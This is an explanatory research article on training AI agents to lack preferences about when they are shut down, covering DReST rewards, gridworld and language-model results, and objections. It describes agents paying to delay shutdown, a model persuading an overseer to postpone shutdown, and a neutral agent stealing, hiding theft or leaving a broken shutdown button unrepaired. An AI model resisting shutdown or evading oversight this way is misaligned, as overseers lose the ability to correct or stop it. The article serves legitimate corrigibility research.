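Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices open. An investment might lower the agent's earnings by 1 if shutdown comes after day one and raise them by 5 if it comes after day two. A stronger property, Neutrality+, settles such cases. If X and Y share the same finite set of possible lengths, the agent chooses X whenever

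$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l)$$

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X if the length is l. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the formula. The investment changes the sum by −1 + 5 = 4, so the agent makes it. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, compare such an agent to a person who is certain that they can't affect their chance of dying at any moment. The agent can plan ahead, but it would make the same investment if shutdown after day one were almost certain.

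### Training an agent to choose at random

Thornley and colleagues' training method, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), gives the agent less reward when it repeats a length it has already chosen. The agent plays a series of short episodes in the same environment, with no memory of earlier episodes and no way to tell which one it is in. In episode i, the reward for collecting a coin of value c is

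$$\lambda^{\,a - (i-1)/k} \times \frac{c}{m}$$

Here a is the number of earlier episodes in which the agent chose the same length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most the agent could have collected in an episode of that length. The constant λ is between 0 and 1, so the reward shrinks as a grows.

Suppose an agent plays two episodes. In each, it can take a coin worth 2 and shut down early, or press a button that delays shutdown and take a coin worth 4. Both coins are the best available for their length, so c/m is 1 either way. With λ set to 0.25 to keep the arithmetic simple, the rewards are:

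| Lengths chosen | First episode | Second episode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, short | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Short, long | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Long, short | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Long, long | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The agent would get the most reward by alternating between short and long episodes, but it can't do this deliberately because it doesn't know what it chose before. It can only choose the long episode with some probability p each time, which gives it an expected total of 1.5 + 3p(1 − p). This is 1.5 if it always makes the same choice, 1.77 if p is 0.9, and 2.25, the maximum, if p is 0.5. If it delays shutdown but takes a coin worth 2 instead of 4, it halves its reward for that episode. It therefore learns to choose the length at random and then do as well as it can within that length.

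Thornley and colleagues prove that this holds for any series of more than one episode. They measure the two parts of the behaviour separately. *Neutrality*, in this narrower sense, is the entropy of the agent's choice of length L, and *usefulness* is the share of the available coin value C that it collects, given the length it chose:

$$\text{neutrality} = -\sum_l P(L=l)\log_2 P(L=l)$$

$$\text{usefulness} = \sum_l P(L=l)\,\frac{E[C \mid L=l]}{\max E[C \mid L=l]}$$

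With two lengths, neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. This score measures how randomly the agent chooses between lengths, but doesn't show whether it would give up reward to change the odds.

### Results in gridworlds

In the main experiment, shutdown came after four moves unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. Thornley and colleagues trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward for coins, over 131,072 episodes each:

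| Training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.199 | 0.936 |
| DReST | 0.995 | 0.900 |

The ordinary agents nearly always delayed shutdown, while the DReST agents did so about half the time. The DReST agents learned to collect coins in about as many episodes as the ordinary agents. Results were similar in eight other gridworlds. In one of them, the agent could collect a coin worth 3 before an early shutdown but only a coin worth 1 if it delayed shutdown, and the DReST agents still delayed about half the time.

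Designers often won't know m, the most an agent could achieve in a given time, so Thornley and colleagues tried leaving it out of the formula in another gridworld, where one coin was always worth 1. The agents' neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the other coin's value ranged from 0.1 to 10, which means they chose the less common length at least 11% of the time. A rough estimate of m may therefore be good enough.

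These agents stored a separate policy for every state, and each trained in only one gridworld, so the experiments couldn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on many gridworlds and tested them on 200 that were not rotated or reflected copies of any training gridworld. In a later version of *Towards shutdownable agents*, the neutrality scores in testing were 0.75 and 0.77 for two standard training algorithms.

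The DReST agents were also 11% and 18% more useful in the new gridworlds than agents with the ordinary reward, although the ordinary agents did better in the gridworlds they had trained on. The researchers suggest that choosing at random makes an agent less likely to memorise its training environments.

### Results in language models

The later version also covers two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each of the 2,048 training prompts offered four options, a good and a bad one with early shutdown and a good and a bad one with late shutdown. On new kinds of task, the average probability of choosing late shutdown fell from 99.5% to 48.7% for Qwen and from 78.9% to 50.2% for Llama. Both models almost never chose the bad options.

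A separate test of 500 prompts comes closer to the question of whether such agents will pay to avoid shutdown. The models could make a late shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score at every length. This always raised the expected score, as blocking the button did in the earlier example, so a neutral agent would refuse and an ordinary one would accept. The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model:

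| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after training | Prompts where paying was the likeliest answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62% → 30% | 59% → 1% |
| Llama | 42% → 23% | 53% → 0% |

The models had trained only on outcomes that were certain, so this result is evidence for the step from POST to neutrality. More randomness can't explain the result, because it would have moved the probabilities towards 50%. But a neutral agent would never pay, and these models would still pay in 30% and 23% of cases if they sampled their answers at random. They would almost never pay if they always gave their most likely answer, so how often they pay depends heavily on how people run them.

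The researchers also checked whether the models had just learned not to interfere with shutdown. When delaying shutdown improved the score at every length, Qwen usually chose to delay it, as a neutral agent would. Llama was reluctant even then, so it seems to have learned a broader aversion to delaying shutdown than its trainers intended. This mistake may be safe, but it shows that two models can learn different rules from the same training.

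In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, the prompts stated that the model could influence a human overseer to delay shutdown. DReST training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

### Objections

One objection is that people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences. Suppose the agent is due to shut down tonight with $3. Somebody offers it shutdown tomorrow with $3 instead, and it may accept because it doesn't rank the two. They then offer shutdown tonight with $2, and it may accept that too. If it accepts both swaps, it loses a dollar, even though it had no reason to refuse either one.

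Thornley replies that agents with gaps can avoid such losses, for example by refusing anything worse than an option they have already given up. An agent that had given up $3 tonight would then refuse $2 tonight. This protects the dollar, but it also means that the agent reliably chooses tomorrow's shutdown over tonight's in that situation, which is the kind of choice POST was supposed to prevent.

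Neutrality may also fail to generalise for the same reasons that other goals do. Trainers might reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent might learn a rule that works only in training. Thornley and colleagues reply that neutrality is much simpler than the full set of things people want from an agent, and that the reward for it is simpler too. The language-model results give this some support, but those models answered multiple-choice questions, and a capable agent acting in the world would have many more ways to influence its shutdown.

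A neutral agent can also be careless about behaviour that gets it shut down. Suppose it can work honestly or steal:

| Action | Earnings if shut down after day one | Earnings if shut down after day two | Chance of a second day | Expected earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly | 10 | 20 | 0.9 | 19 |
| Steal | 15 | 25 | 0.1 | 16 |

An ordinary agent works honestly because it prefers to keep running. A neutral agent steals, because stealing earns more no matter when shutdown comes. Thornley accepts this and argues that any shutdownable agent must be reckless in this sense. The same numbers could describe a choice between disabling the shutdown button, which earns 10 or 20, and working, which earns 15 or 25. An agent that cares only about its earnings and how long it runs can't choose honest work in the first case without choosing to disable the button in the second.

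The proposed remedy is to shut down the agent that steals and retrain it to value honesty. That works if people notice the theft in time. A neutral agent won't give anything up to hide the theft, but it might hide it if it could do so without giving anything up.

The agent can still be careful about other dangers. A history's length is the time until people press the button, so being hit by a car doesn't shorten the history. A delivery robot that would be useless after an accident still has a reason to wait for traffic.

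Thorstad objects that POST makes agents less useful when a longer run is worth more. In his example, an agent can run for two moves or press a button to run for five and collect more coins. The DReST agent chooses between them at random, however many coins the longer run would bring. Its usefulness score doesn't fall, because the score only compares runs of the same length. Thorstad likens this to refusing to pay taxes because one would be richer whether or not one goes to jail, which ignores how refusing affects the chance of jail.

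Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that total coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness, but an agent trained to maximise them would prefer longer runs and might resist shutdown. Whether preventing this is worth the loss of usefulness depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown if they aren't trained to have no preference about it. Thorstad questions whether such resistance is likely.

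Like a compensating reward, neutrality gives the agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working, because an agent that never uses resources to change the odds of shutdown won't use them to repair a broken button. Designers would have to reward repairs as part of the task. A reply in the comments on *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that POST also doesn't stop an agent from building other agents, but adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't use resources to build others in secret.

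### Events other than shutdown

The experiments all concern shutdown, but the same training could in principle apply to any event with a few possible outcomes. The agent would rank two histories only if the event turned out the same way in both. Trainers would reduce the agent's reward for repeating an outcome, so they would need to know which outcome had occurred, and the agent would need to be able to bring about each outcome during training.

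This might suit an event such as a user correcting the agent's goal. An agent with Neutrality+ ignores how likely the event is, and it can often do its current task without that information. A forecaster can't. Under the quadratic score, a neutral forecaster that states a probability of q would add its score if the event happens to its score if it doesn't:

$$[1 - (1-q)^2] + [1 - q^2]$$

This sum is largest when q is 0.5, whatever the evidence. If the forecaster gave the two outcomes different fixed weights, it would state a different number, but that number still wouldn't depend on the evidence.

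The wristband robot has the same problem. These are its expected rewards if it is neutral about whether a customer has a wristband at the bar:

| Action at the door | Customer has a wristband at the bar | Customer has none |
|---|---|---|
| Give a wristband | 1 | −1 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Ask for ID | 0 | −1 |

If the robot gives someone a wristband and they have none later, staff must have caught a mistake, so the robot loses 1. If it refuses and they have one later, staff also caught a mistake, but the drink reward offsets the penalty. The table is the same for someone who looks adult and someone who looks underage, because their appearance changes only the probabilities. The neutral robot therefore no longer has a reason to give everyone a wristband, but nothing in its rewards gives it a reason to look at the customers.
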